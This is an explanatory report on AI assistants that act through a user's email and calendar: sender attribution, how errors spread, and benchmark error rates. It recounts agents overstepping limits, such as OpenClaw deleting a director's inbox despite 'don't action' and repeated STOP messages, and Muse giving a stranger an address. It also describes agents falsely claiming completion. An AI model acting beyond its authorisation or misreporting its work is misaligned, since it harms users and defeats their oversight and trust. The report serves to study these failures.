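|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| A colleague with Send on Behalf | Dana | The colleague | The colleague on behalf of Dana |
| A colleague with Send As | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| An agent using Dana's access | Dana | Dana | Dana |

An agent with delegated access doesn't need either right to send from Dana's address, because it uses her own right to send. Microsoft usually sets both fields to the signed-in user, which for the assistant is Dana. Her suppliers would therefore get more information about a human secretary with Send on Behalf than about her AI assistant. The assistant could appear as a separate sender if it had its own account and the right to send on Dana's behalf.

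If someone has both Send As and Send on Behalf rights for a group address, Exchange uses Send As, according to Microsoft's *Allow members to send as or send on behalf of a group*. An administrator who wants recipients to see the delegate's name therefore has to grant Send on Behalf without Send As.

Dana may not find a copy of what the assistant sent. Microsoft's programming interface normally saves sent mail in the Sent Items folder, but an application can switch this off for individual messages. Dana would then have to rely on the assistant's record or ask an administrator to search the logs.

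### Why the Sender field is not reliable

An email's Sender field could name the AI assistant that sent it. In August 2025, participants on an IETF mailing list discussed messages with "Boss Bob" in From and "Company Travel Assistant" in Sender. In *Re*, a contribution to that discussion, Levine (2025) saw an advantage in letting the recipient choose which of the two to answer, but had not seen anyone use Sender to validate mail and doubted that DMARC would ever do so.

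Ma and colleagues showed how easily the Sender field can mislead people. They set up a mail server with working SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and sent messages with their own address in From and a forged one in Sender, such as an administrator's address at Google. All 16 mail providers they tested delivered the messages to the inbox without a warning. Three deleted the forged field and one replaced it with the envelope address, but most left it unchanged.

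Mail software differed in whether and how it showed that a delegate had sent a message. Of 20 mail programs, 13 displayed a delegate, all using the name in the Sender field, while Gmail's website used the envelope address. A recipient could therefore see the true delegate on the website and a false one for the same message in a mail program on their phone.

The researchers also combined a forged Sender field with irregular From fields. In one attack, From contained both Alice's address and the attacker's, while Sender repeated Alice's. Some receiving servers authenticated the attacker's address and accepted the message, and many mail programs then displayed Alice as the author. Of the 16 providers, 8 delivered at least one of six such attacks to the inbox, and all 20 mail programs were vulnerable to at least one.

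The researchers reported the problem to the affected providers in January 2024. When they published, 163.com, 139.com and Coremail had reproduced the attacks and were still investigating. An updated version of the mail program Evolution remained vulnerable. Companies may have fixed their software since, but the current DMARC standard does not authenticate the Sender field.

DMARC's designers deliberately left out the Sender field. Herr and Levine explain that mail programs treat the field inconsistently, so a server might approve a message because of an address the recipient never sees. An attacker could then forge a Sender that passes and put anything in From. The designers also considered the field's use too unreliable and wanted to avoid ambiguity about which domain's policy applies. For messages with several domains in From, the standard describes testing each domain and applying the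 strictest policy, but doesn't require receiving servers to do so.

Ma and colleagues propose that receiving servers compare the Sender header with the envelope address and correct the header when the two don't match, with an exception for specialised delivery services. This would remove many false labels. It would not reveal that Dana's assistant sent a message, because the envelope also carries Dana's address and the sending service didn't record the assistant's role in the message.

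### The proposal for Agent-of headers

In *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, Google employees Chuang and Gustafsson (2026) propose email header fields that would explicitly identify an agent. They argue that people should be able to recognise mail from agents and know which humans are responsible for them. If an agent sends unwanted mail, for example, the recipient could ask the responsible person to stop it.

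The simpler field, Agent-of, contains one or more email addresses of the people responsible. In the confirmation to the hinge supplier, it would look like this:

```
Agent-of: dana@cabinets.example
```

The other field, Agent-attribution, is for software to read. It holds JSON data encoded as a string and can describe more complicated arrangements of responsibility and delegation. A public registry is expected to define the possible entries later. Either field shows that an agent sent the message, and if both are present, the receiving system should combine the names in them. When one agent creates another, it should pass on the details of who is responsible.

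Senders should sign the fields with DKIM. If a result from DKIM2, a proposed successor, is available, a receiving system should use that. Otherwise, it must verify that the DKIM signature is valid and covers the fields before using them. To accept the responsible person's identity, it must also check that the person's domain aligns with the signing domain, which prevents an unrelated company from naming Dana as the owner of its spamming agent.

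However, the alignment check only compares domains. If an agent at Dana's company named one of her colleagues as the responsible person, the check would still pass because they share a domain. The check can also reject a true statement. If an assistant with an address at its maker's domain named Dana in Agent-of, and only the maker's domain signed the message, the supplier's system could not use her identity, even though she was responsible.

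Chuang and Gustafsson warn that the presence of a field does not imply trustworthiness. The sender claims that an agent created the message and that certain people are responsible for it. A signature shows which domain signed these claims and that nobody altered them afterwards, but whoever runs the domain may be lying or mistaken. Even if both claims are true, the message may still contain errors, such as a wrong date.

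The proposal is an early-stage Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. Its authors intend it as an experimental specification outside the IETF's standards process. The first version, dated 19 June 2026, expires on 21 December 2026 unless they update or replace it, and no newer version seems to have appeared by early December. Drafts lapse after six months and authors can submit a new version later, so expiry alone would not mean Google had abandoned the idea.

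### Attribution in Workspace Studio

Google already has a more limited form of attribution in Workspace Studio, which lets employees build automated "flows" without programming. At first, flows could draft an email but not send it. On 17 August 2026, Google announced in *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* that flows could now carry out actions such as sending email themselves.

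A new setting, still in beta, lets administrators choose whether these actions appear under the owner's identity, as if the employee had acted personally, or under the name of the flow, with information about its owner. Google made the second option the default. Under that default, if Dana built a flow called "Delivery confirmations", a recipient could see that name and hers.

This is better than leaving each employee to decide whether to mention the automation. But the setting applies only to newly created flows, so an unlabelled message may still come from an older one. It also covers only Google's own flows, not an outside assistant that Dana connects through a consent screen. In its announcement, Google doesn't explain how the label appears to someone who uses another mail service, which matters for a supplier in Italy.

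### Will only honest senders label their agents?

Criminals won't use any of these labels. A scammer who automates fraudulent invoices, for example, has no reason to add an Agent-of field. A missing label therefore can't show that a human wrote the message, and a mail service that trusted unlabelled mail more would reward people who hide their agents.

The objection is right about fraud, but a label that only honest senders use is still useful for mistakes like this one. Dana and the maker of her assistant are honest, and the supplier still ended up with the wrong date. A label could have prompted the planner to ask why a customer suddenly wanted hinges a month early. It would also have helped the planner go straight to Dana instead of writing back and forth with the assistant.

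Honest senders have reasons to leave the label off. Dana may worry that suppliers will take labelled mail less seriously or answer it later, and an assistant's maker may worry that customers will switch to a competitor that doesn't label its mail. Mail providers could reduce this problem by adding the label themselves. Google already logs which application makes each request, so it would not have to rely on the assistant to identify itself.

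This would be hard because an ordinary phone mail app also sends through a token, so Google would have to know which applications are agents. Even then, it would miss an agent that operates Gmail through Dana's browser.

A label such as "agent of Dana" might also mislead people. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, half of those who saw an internal-looking delegate accepted a phishing email, while some participants became suspicious because of the delegate. The label may therefore not make recipients more careful, and some may take it as a sign of an official company system. Attackers would also learn from it that an agent probably reads the mailbox, which would help them if they wanted to plant instructions in an email.

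Whether Dana read the sentence before it went out matters more to the planner than whether software wrote it. Agent-of does not distinguish a message she checked from one the assistant sent while she was in a meeting. The more flexible Agent-attribution field could perhaps record her approval, but the draft does not define an entry for it. If assistants eventually write most business email, a label without that information will appear on nearly everything, and the planner will probably stop noticing it.

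## How does one wrong action reach other people and systems?

The planner at the hinge supplier could have questioned the date, but many of the recipients of Dana's emails and calendar changes are software systems that act on a message before anyone reads it. By the time a person gets involved, the change may have passed through several systems, and that person may have no way of knowing that an assistant started it.

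### How a calendar change travels

Calendar programs from different companies describe meetings in a common format called iCalendar. A companion standard, RFC 5546, defines the messages these programs exchange. The organiser's program sends a REQUEST to invite people or change a meeting, and a CANCEL to call it off. A guest's program answers with a REPLY, or with a COUNTER if the guest proposes another time. These messages usually travel by email between companies.

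Every meeting has a fixed identifier and a sequence number, which the organiser's program raises after an important change, such as a new date. When an update arrives, the guest's program finds the meeting with the same identifier and replaces the old details if the update's sequence number is higher. Many programs do this before the guest opens the message.

Normally only the organiser can change a meeting for everyone, so the same tool call can affect one person's calendar or the whole group's. If Dana's assistant deletes a meeting, it disappears only from her calendar when she is a guest, but is cancelled for everyone when she is the organiser. For repeating meetings, Google's programming interface uses one identifier for the whole series and others for the individual dates, so an assistant that picks the wrong one can cancel a year of weekly meetings instead of a single meeting.

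An application that changes an event through Google's interface can choose whom to notify with the sendUpdates setting, which has three values: "all", "externalOnly" for guests who don't use Google Calendar, and "none". Google warns that "none", which might seem the prudent choice for a fallible assistant, can leave outside calendars out of date and even cause some people to lose the event. Guests on Google Calendar would still get the new date, but no email about it.

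Microsoft Graph has no comparable switch. It sends invitations when an application creates a meeting with attendees, and it sends cancellations when the application deletes a meeting from the organiser's calendar.

### Rooms, tickets and customer records

Calendar systems treat a meeting room as a guest with its own address. The room's calendar typically accepts an invitation if the room is free and declines if it isn't. When a meeting moves, the room's old slot becomes free immediately, and the next person to request it gets it.

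Email sent to a support or facilities address often goes to a ticketing system such as Zendesk, which opens a ticket for each new email and usually sends an acknowledgement. A calendar notice is also an email, so it can open a ticket too. The acknowledgement goes to Dana's mailbox, where her assistant may reply and trigger another acknowledgement.

RFC 3834, a 2004 standard, is meant to prevent such loops. Under it, automatic replies should carry an Auto-Submitted header, and automatic responders should not reply to messages that have one. If the assistant's mail lacks the header, as Dana's own mail does, the ticketing system can't use it to tell the assistant's messages from hers.

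Sales teams often connect their mailboxes to a customer database such as Salesforce or HubSpot, which can automatically log emails and meetings on the customer's record. At the hinge supplier, "We confirm delivery on 4 March" could end up on the record for Dana's company, where a salesperson might read it months later without the rest of the thread. Dana's correction would appear as a separate entry and would not replace the wrong one.

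Other rules trigger actions when a message arrives. An employee can use Microsoft's Power Automate to build a workflow that looks for certain words in incoming mail and updates a spreadsheet or alerts a colleague. A supplier could use one to move an order whenever a customer's email contains the order number and the word "confirm". Whoever built that rule probably assumed that a customer who confirmed a date had looked at it.

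A person can spread an agent's mistake to other systems, just as an automated rule can. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent to help answer a technical question on a company forum. According to FAUN.dev, the agent posted its answer directly instead of offering a draft. The advice was wrong, and a second engineer who followed it accidentally changed access controls. Shopifreaks' *Meta's rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (2026) reports that this exposed company and user-related data to unauthorised engineers for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

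### The mailbox as a key to other accounts

Dana's mailbox also receives links and codes for getting into her other accounts. For example, if anyone clicks "Forgot password?" on a haulier's booking site where she has an account and enters her address, the site emails her a link for choosing a new password. Other sites use no password and email a sign-in link or a six-digit code instead. Both kinds of site treat access to the mailbox as proof that the person is Dana.

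A program with gmail.readonly can't change anything in Gmail, but it may be able to reset the user's password on another service. It would have to request the reset, which requires no secret information, then read the email and open the link. An assistant with only mail tools can't do all of this by itself, but a personal agent with a web browser can, and so can a thief who has stolen the access token. Even gmail.metadata, which covers only labels and headers, is not entirely safe, because some services put the reset code in the subject line.

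This matters even if nobody attacks Dana. If she asks an agent with a browser to book a truck and it isn't signed in to the booking site, it may request a login code, read it in her mailbox and continue. She might be glad it did, but she never granted access to that account, and Google's consent screen could not have listed it. The formula for effective permission also leaves it out when applied only to Gmail.

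If the agent resets the password, Dana can reset it again because she still controls the mailbox, but a second reset doesn't cancel a truck the agent booked in the meantime.

The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, forbid sending one-time sign-in codes by email, partly because a password may be all that protects a mailbox. Commercial sites don't have to follow those guidelines, and many don't. Dana is safer on sites where she signs in with a passkey or an authenticator app, provided the site doesn't let people replace either one by email.

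### A delivery meeting on the wrong day

Dana has organised a meeting for 9 a.m. on 24 June, when a truckload of cabinet doors is due. She has invited twelve attendees: seven colleagues, three people at the door supplier, the haulier's dispatcher and her company's facilities address. She has also booked the room beside the loading bay.

On 8 June, the warehouse manager emails her: "Can we move the delivery meeting to 12?" The manager means noon. Dana's assistant, which may change events without asking her, takes it to mean 12 June. It makes one call to the calendar tool, with notices switched on for all guests. In shortened form, the supplier's calendar program receives this:

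```
METHOD:REQUEST
UID:doors-delivery@cabinets.example
SEQUENCE:1
ORGANIZER:mailto:dana@cabinets.example
DTSTART:20260612T090000
SUMMARY:Delivery meeting: cabinet doors
```

The original invitation had sequence number 0, so the new date replaces the old one. The room's calendar accepts 12 June and releases 24 June, which the sales team books that afternoon for a customer visit. The facilities system opens a ticket, and a technician hires a forklift for 12 June. The door supplier will have only half the order ready by then, but its staff assume that Dana needs doors urgently, so they split the shipment and ask the haulier for an earlier truck.

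The next morning, the warehouse manager notices the date and phones Dana. This is what she can do about each step:

| What happened | Can it be undone, and by whom? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The event moved to 12 June | Yes, by Dana or the assistant, with one edit | Nothing in her own calendar |
| Twelve attendees received a notice | No. Dana can only send a correction | Whatever they read, and any plans they changed |
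| The room gave up 24 June | Only if the sales team gives it back or an administrator overrides the booking | The sales team may have to move its customer |
| Facilities opened a ticket and hired a forklift | Facilities can close the ticket and ask the hire firm to cancel | Possibly a cancellation fee |
| The supplier split the shipment | The supplier can reverse this until the truck leaves | Packing work and perhaps the haulier's charge. After departure, half the doors arrive early |

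Dana fully controls only the first step. When she moves the meeting back to noon on 24 June, her program raises the sequence number to 2, and the attendees' calendars soon match again. But that edit doesn't get the room back or cancel the forklift, and its notice could open a second ticket at facilities instead of closing the first. Because of one tool call by the assistant, she has to send twelve more notices and have at least three conversations.

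Database engineers call a step like Dana's correction a compensating transaction, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Most repairs to email are of this kind. Gmail's "Undo" button works by delaying a message for up to 30 seconds, and it isn't available for mail that an assistant sends through the programming interface. Microsoft's recall function can remove a message from mailboxes within the same organisation but not from a supplier's, and the recipient may already have read it.

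Dana also has to work out what needs repairing. Google logged the calendar edit, the facilities system logged a ticket, and the supplier recorded a changed shipment, but no record connects the three. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes that when agents make purchases, every company involved in a task keep the same short-lived reference, along with the time and outcome of its own decision. An iCalendar message could carry such a reference in a custom field. The reference would help only if the supplier's staff or software copied it into the shipping system, and they would have little reason to do that for an ordinary meeting.

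### Shane Mac's bank balance

Shane Mac's finance agent, a Grok Bot, posted his bank details on his company's Slack. The action was easy to reverse, but its effect was not. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's complaint that the agent had posted the balances "As me", so the message appeared under his own name. The message included details of spending on a home gym in a barn, down to the drains for a septic tank.

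When Mac confronted the bot, it apologised and offered to delete the Slack message if it was still up. But colleagues who had already read it would still know what was in his account.

InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian news site, attributes the leak to a mix-up of chat names. Ancell's *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (2026) points out that Mac's agents shared one cloud computer. The two explanations are compatible, since the similar names would explain why the agent chose the wrong chat and the shared computer would explain why it was able to post there.

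The shared access seems the more serious problem. If the finance agent had confused the names but had no connection to the company's Slack, its attempt to post would have failed. Mac's instruction to report only to him didn't remove that connection. He had given the agents separate jobs and could easily have believed that their access was separate too.

The same thing could happen to Dana even if no bank account were involved. Suppose she uses one agent for supplier mail and another for her private appointments, and both use the same connections. The appointments agent might put the reason for a hospital visit in the delivery calendar, where the whole warehouse can read it.

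### Reading for one person and answering many

Mac's agent used his permissions to read information, then sent it to people who didn't have those permissions. This can also happen when an agent posts in the right place. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, and a junior analyst asks it about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent looks for the answer in files that the officer may open, including executive salaries, and its reply shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns.

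OAuth doesn't prevent this. The service confirms that the officer may read the file, but it doesn't check who will read the agent's reply.

Calendars create the same problem less obviously, because everyone invited to a meeting can usually read its description. If Dana's assistant prepares for the delivery meeting by adding "backup supplier quoted 8% less" to the description, it is using an email Dana is entitled to read, but the three people invited from the door supplier can see the note too.

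Kolhe's remedy is to work out who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything, and then to give it only what all of them may see:

*usable data = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ*

Here P₁ is the data the first reader may see, P₂ the data the second may see, and so on for all n readers. In the scenario, the analyst may not see the salary file, so the agent never fetches it. Kolhe prefers this to filtering the finished reply, because a filter has to detect sensitive material that the agent has already read.

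The rule would have stopped Mac's agent, since none of his colleagues had any right to see his bank account. It works well in a company channel, where one system records everybody's permissions, but less well in email. The door supplier has no rights in the systems of Dana's company, so on a strict reading the intersection is empty, and the assistant couldn't tell the supplier its own order number. A looser rule might let the assistant repeat anything that a recipient has already received or written in the same thread. Even then, a recipient can forward the reply, and people who join a Slack channel later can often read the earlier messages.

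Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells access-control software, so the argument also supports a product. The argument is sound for the Slack scenario, but Kolhe stretches it by presenting four security flaws from 2025 as the same pattern. In the ServiceNow flaw, an attacker could impersonate a legitimate user, so a check on what that user may see would have passed.

Meta's consumer agent Muse may have had a more basic fault, which was mixing up conversations between accounts. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which employees worried about this after Muse sent users chats that seemed meant for other people. If they were right, comparing permissions would not have been enough, because the system was misidentifying whose data it was handling.

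### Do the links make mistakes worse?

A better-connected account can make a mistake more harmful, but its connections can also expose the mistake. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw in February 2026, raises the concern that small conceptual mistakes can grow into irreversible changes to systems. The delivery meeting fits this description, but the warehouse manager was one of the twelve attendees and noticed the wrong date within a day.

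Suppose that each of n recipients independently has a chance p of spotting the error and telling Dana before acting on it. The chance that at least one of them does is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each recipient independently has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that at least one notices is 10% with one recipient and about 72% with twelve. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how quickly extra readers can improve the odds. If the assistant had moved a private reminder instead, only Dana could have noticed.

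Under the same assumption, an average of almost 11 of the 12 recipients don't raise the alarm. A warning from the warehouse manager protects them only if it arrives before they act. In the example, the technician had hired the forklift and the supplier had begun to split the shipment before the manager phoned, but the truck had not left. So the links had already caused some costs by the time they helped Dana avoid the largest one.

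The formula also overestimates the chance that a recipient will spot the mistake. The facilities address is handled by software that won't notice it, which reduces the chance to about 69%. The other eleven recipients are not independent, because they all see the same genuine notice from Dana, and each may assume that someone closer to the delivery has checked it. Those at the supplier have less reason to doubt the date than the warehouse manager, who asked for the change.

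Users sometimes learn of an agent's mistake only from the harm it causes. Toronto-based content creator Matt Robb let the AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026) recounts in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Muse struck a deal and gave a buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about the arrangement until the stranger was outside the house, and by then he couldn't take back the address. Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation it already had.

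At the other extreme, a mistake that nobody notices can last a long time. If Dana's assistant creates a filter that sends a small supplier's mail straight to the trash, no one gets a notice. The supplier assumes she is busy, and Dana assumes the supplier has nothing to report. She may find out only when an order fails to arrive, and by then Gmail will have permanently deleted any message that was in the trash for more than 30 days.

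The damage from an agent's mistake depends heavily on whether somebody notices it before the first irreversible step. A mistake can do less damage if it reaches people who know the subject and have time to object, but it usually does more if it reaches software that acts at once. If the door supplier had used an agent to read its mail and book its trucks, the haulier might have received the new order within minutes of the notice, long before the warehouse manager looked at the calendar.

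## How often do agents go wrong when nobody is attacking them?

In February 2026, Summer Yue saw her AI agent making a mistake but couldn't stop it from her phone. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program she ran on a Mac mini at home.

Meta's AI Alignment director was already using OpenClaw to archive old mail in some of her accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox", but on her much larger real inbox, the agent began clearing out mail without asking.

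Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced Yue's posts on a blog and described her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and one of its commands included the comment "Nuclear option". Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended all the agent's processes on it.

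Press reports disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands. Windows Central's figure is consistent with TechBriefly's and is probably about right. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* mentions only an attempt to delete emails, but Yue's posts, which give no number, describe the agent as deleting her inbox. The loss may not have been permanent, because the commands in the screenshot moved Gmail messages to the trash instead of erasing them at once.

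It is less clear why Yue's stop messages failed. PC Gamer quotes a reply to her claiming that OpenClaw aborts whatever it is doing if the user sends only the word "stop". Yue never sent that word by itself. If the reply is right, the software probably passed her longer messages to the model as ordinary text. That is a poor design for an emergency, since a panicking user is unlikely to remember the exact command. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the weeks of success on the test inbox.

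### How compaction drops instructions

Yue blames the original failure on compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and every email the agent reads counts towards that limit. When the session nears the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise it, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Yue says her large inbox triggered compaction and the summary left out her instruction to wait. Nothing outside the model enforced that instruction.

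The agent later apologised and told Yue that it had violated her rule, but this doesn't show that the rule was still in its summary while it was deleting her emails. Yue had just complained that it was deleting emails without her approval, so it could have based the apology on her complaint alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested her explanation by recreating the situation. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it an inbox, tools for listing, reading and deleting emails, and an instruction not to act until told. After 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the software compacted the session. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

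The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30. These results make Yue's explanation credible, though they can't prove what happened on her computer.

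The problem affects more than one model. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then some ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule when it had the full conversation. Once the conversation had been compacted into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Violations of the rule against outside email rose by 62 percentage points, one of the largest increases. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a typical product.

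A summary seems to preserve what the agent needs to continue its task, but it may drop an instruction to wait, because the agent can keep deleting emails without it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found this pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Compaction dropped 6.2% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch.

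Where the user puts the instruction matters too. Compaction did not weaken a rule at all when Chen placed it in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software does not summarise. If Dana wants her assistant to leave certain suppliers alone, she should say so in its permanent settings rather than in a chat, provided the product also leaves those settings out of its summarising.

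### WorkBench in 2024 and 2026

Dana can't estimate how often to expect trouble from one widely shared case. Researchers measure how often agents go wrong by giving them tasks in a simulated office and comparing what changed with what should have changed.

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated office with 500 emails, 300 calendar events and three other databases. Each of its 690 tasks had exactly one correct outcome. An agent could take any route to that outcome, but any other change to the databases counted as a side effect. GPT-4, the best model at the time, completed 43% of the tasks and caused side effects in 26%. The side-effect rate was 22% for calendar tasks and 6% for email tasks.

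Some of GPT-4's mistakes were basic. Asked to forward emails about a staff roster to a colleague named Fatima, it sent one to fatima@example.com, an address it had made up instead of searching for the real one. Asked to cancel the user's next meeting with Nadia, it cancelled a different meeting. When asked to cancel all future meetings with someone, it could miss some because the search tool returned at most five results and GPT-4 didn't search again.

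Two years later, *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the 690 tasks and caused side effects in 1.9%, or about 13. Models had almost stopped inventing addresses, although GPT-5.5 invented one. They still sometimes treated search results as complete when the search had stopped at five.

The corrections make the two years' results hard to compare directly. They raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% in a setup that let it retry some failed attempts. That increase is far too small to explain the whole improvement. A more serious concern is that the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from real progress.

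### Less flattering results

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) imitated Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack more closely and gave six models 44 tasks. Of these, 20 measured ordinary success and 24 tested whether an agent would do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. When the models ran in OpenClaw with full instructions, they acted unsafely in 7% to 23% of safety-task runs.

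The researchers designed the safety tasks to provoke violations, and some contain planted instructions, which makes them attacks. The results therefore don't show what Dana should expect on an ordinary morning. They do cast doubt on Styles and Miller's conclusion from WorkBench that more capable models are also safer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in ClawsBench and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions. GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate, partly because it refused some tasks.

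*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study with 206 email and office tasks, reports the lowest scores. The best of the eight model configurations tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. A call that runs without an error can still move the wrong meeting. Sonnet passed just 2 of the 12 tasks that involved changing a calendar.

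Some EmailBench tasks needed tools that the agents didn't have, but this doesn't explain the low scores, because pass rates were even lower without the tasks the researchers had identified as affected. Sonnet also did worst on the tasks labelled easiest, which may point to faults in the tasks or the grading. Singh and colleagues don't report how often failures did any harm, such as sending a supplier the wrong date. An agent can also fail a task by giving up without changing anything.

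| Test | Model | Tasks completed | Harmful side effects or unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench, 2024 | GPT-4 | 43% | 26% |
| WorkBench, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| WorkBench, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% |
| WorkBench, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 16.8% |
| WorkBench, 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| ClawsBench, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% of safety runs |
| ClawsBench, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% of safety runs |
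| EmailBench, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | Not reported |

For clear, self-contained requests, the WorkBench figures come closest to measuring how often agents go wrong without being attacked. A reasonable estimate for the best models tested is a few per cent of tasks. Dana's choice of model makes a large difference, since the rates in the 2026 run range from 1.9% to 44.3%.

Dana's real mailbox would be harder for an agent than the test mailboxes. WorkBench has 500 emails and EmailBench 65, whereas someone who has dealt with suppliers for years may have tens of thousands. Yue's agent also passed its test on a small inbox. WorkBench can't test ambiguous contacts either, because every task has a single correct outcome. If Dana writes "send Marco the new drawings" and knows a Marco at the hinge supplier and another at a competing firm, the agent should probably ask which one she means.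 WorkBench can't give credit for asking, because each task is a single request with no further conversation.

The tests also count mistakes without rating their severity. WorkBench classes both a chart that covers the wrong week and an email to the wrong person as side effects.

### Five kinds of error

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) uses the term "harmful misoperation" for damage that an agent does without an attacker, when it turns a vague or partly understood request into actions the user didn't intend. For a mailbox and calendar, it helps to divide such errors by what went wrong:

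| Error | Example from the tests |
|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | GPT-4 forwarded a staff roster email to an address it had made up |
| Wrong content | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a figure of $278,000 where the real one was $3.2 million |
| Wrong scope | Claude Opus 4.6 created at least 23 permanent Gmail filters when asked for a one-time clean-up |
| Acting too early | A model booked a meeting about a colleague's overdue tasks when none was overdue yet |
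| False report of completion | GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 posted messages to Slack's own bot and reported that the intended person had received them |

The 4 March confirmation had the wrong content, and Shane Mac's agent picked the wrong recipients for his bank balance. Some cases belong in two rows. Yue's agent acted too early, before she had approved anything, and it went beyond her request, which was only for suggestions.

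Errors of scope are hard to prevent by making models more capable. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats them as an authorisation problem, since an agent can finish its task and still do damage by taking extra steps that seemed reasonable for the goal. Users rarely list everything that is off limits. When Dana asks for a tidy inbox, she probably won't think to add "and don't create any filters".

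A false report is a wrong answer about an action, so unlike the other four, it need not change anything outside the conversation. It can be just as harmful, because the user no longer has a reason to check. If the assistant tells Dana that it has corrected the delivery date with the supplier when it hasn't, she will probably stop worrying about the hinges until the freight bill arrives.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing at simulated customer service tasks. Agents from eight model families did so in 36% of 1,730 failed runs. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That difference suggests checking helps, though the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

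The check should look at the mailbox itself, such as Dana's Sent folder. Advani also asked other language models to judge from the record of a run whether the agent had succeeded, and they were easily fooled by a confident closing message. Even the best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Users run into the same problem outside tests. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 679 reports (10.3%) described agents misrepresenting what they had done. People rarely post about tasks that went well, so this figure doesn't show how often agents do this across all tasks. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its model evaluations, and OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misaligned behaviours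 it has found in coding work.

### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose Dana's assistant takes 40 actions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Both figures are invented. In 20 working days, it takes 800 actions, and the chance of at least one wrong action is:

*1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 98%*

She should expect about four wrong actions in the month. But there is a 37% chance of none in the first five days, which is long enough for her to start trusting the assistant and stop checking. To bring the chance of any wrong action in the month below 5%, the assistant could get no more than about one action in 15,600 wrong.

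The benchmarks measure errors per task, and a task may take several actions. If Dana gave the assistant ten tasks a day and it matched Claude Fable 5's rate of 1.9%, the chance of at least one harmful side effect in 20 days would again be about 98%. The figure of ten tasks a day is also invented, and the assistant's real rate of harmful side effects could be higher or lower than in the test.

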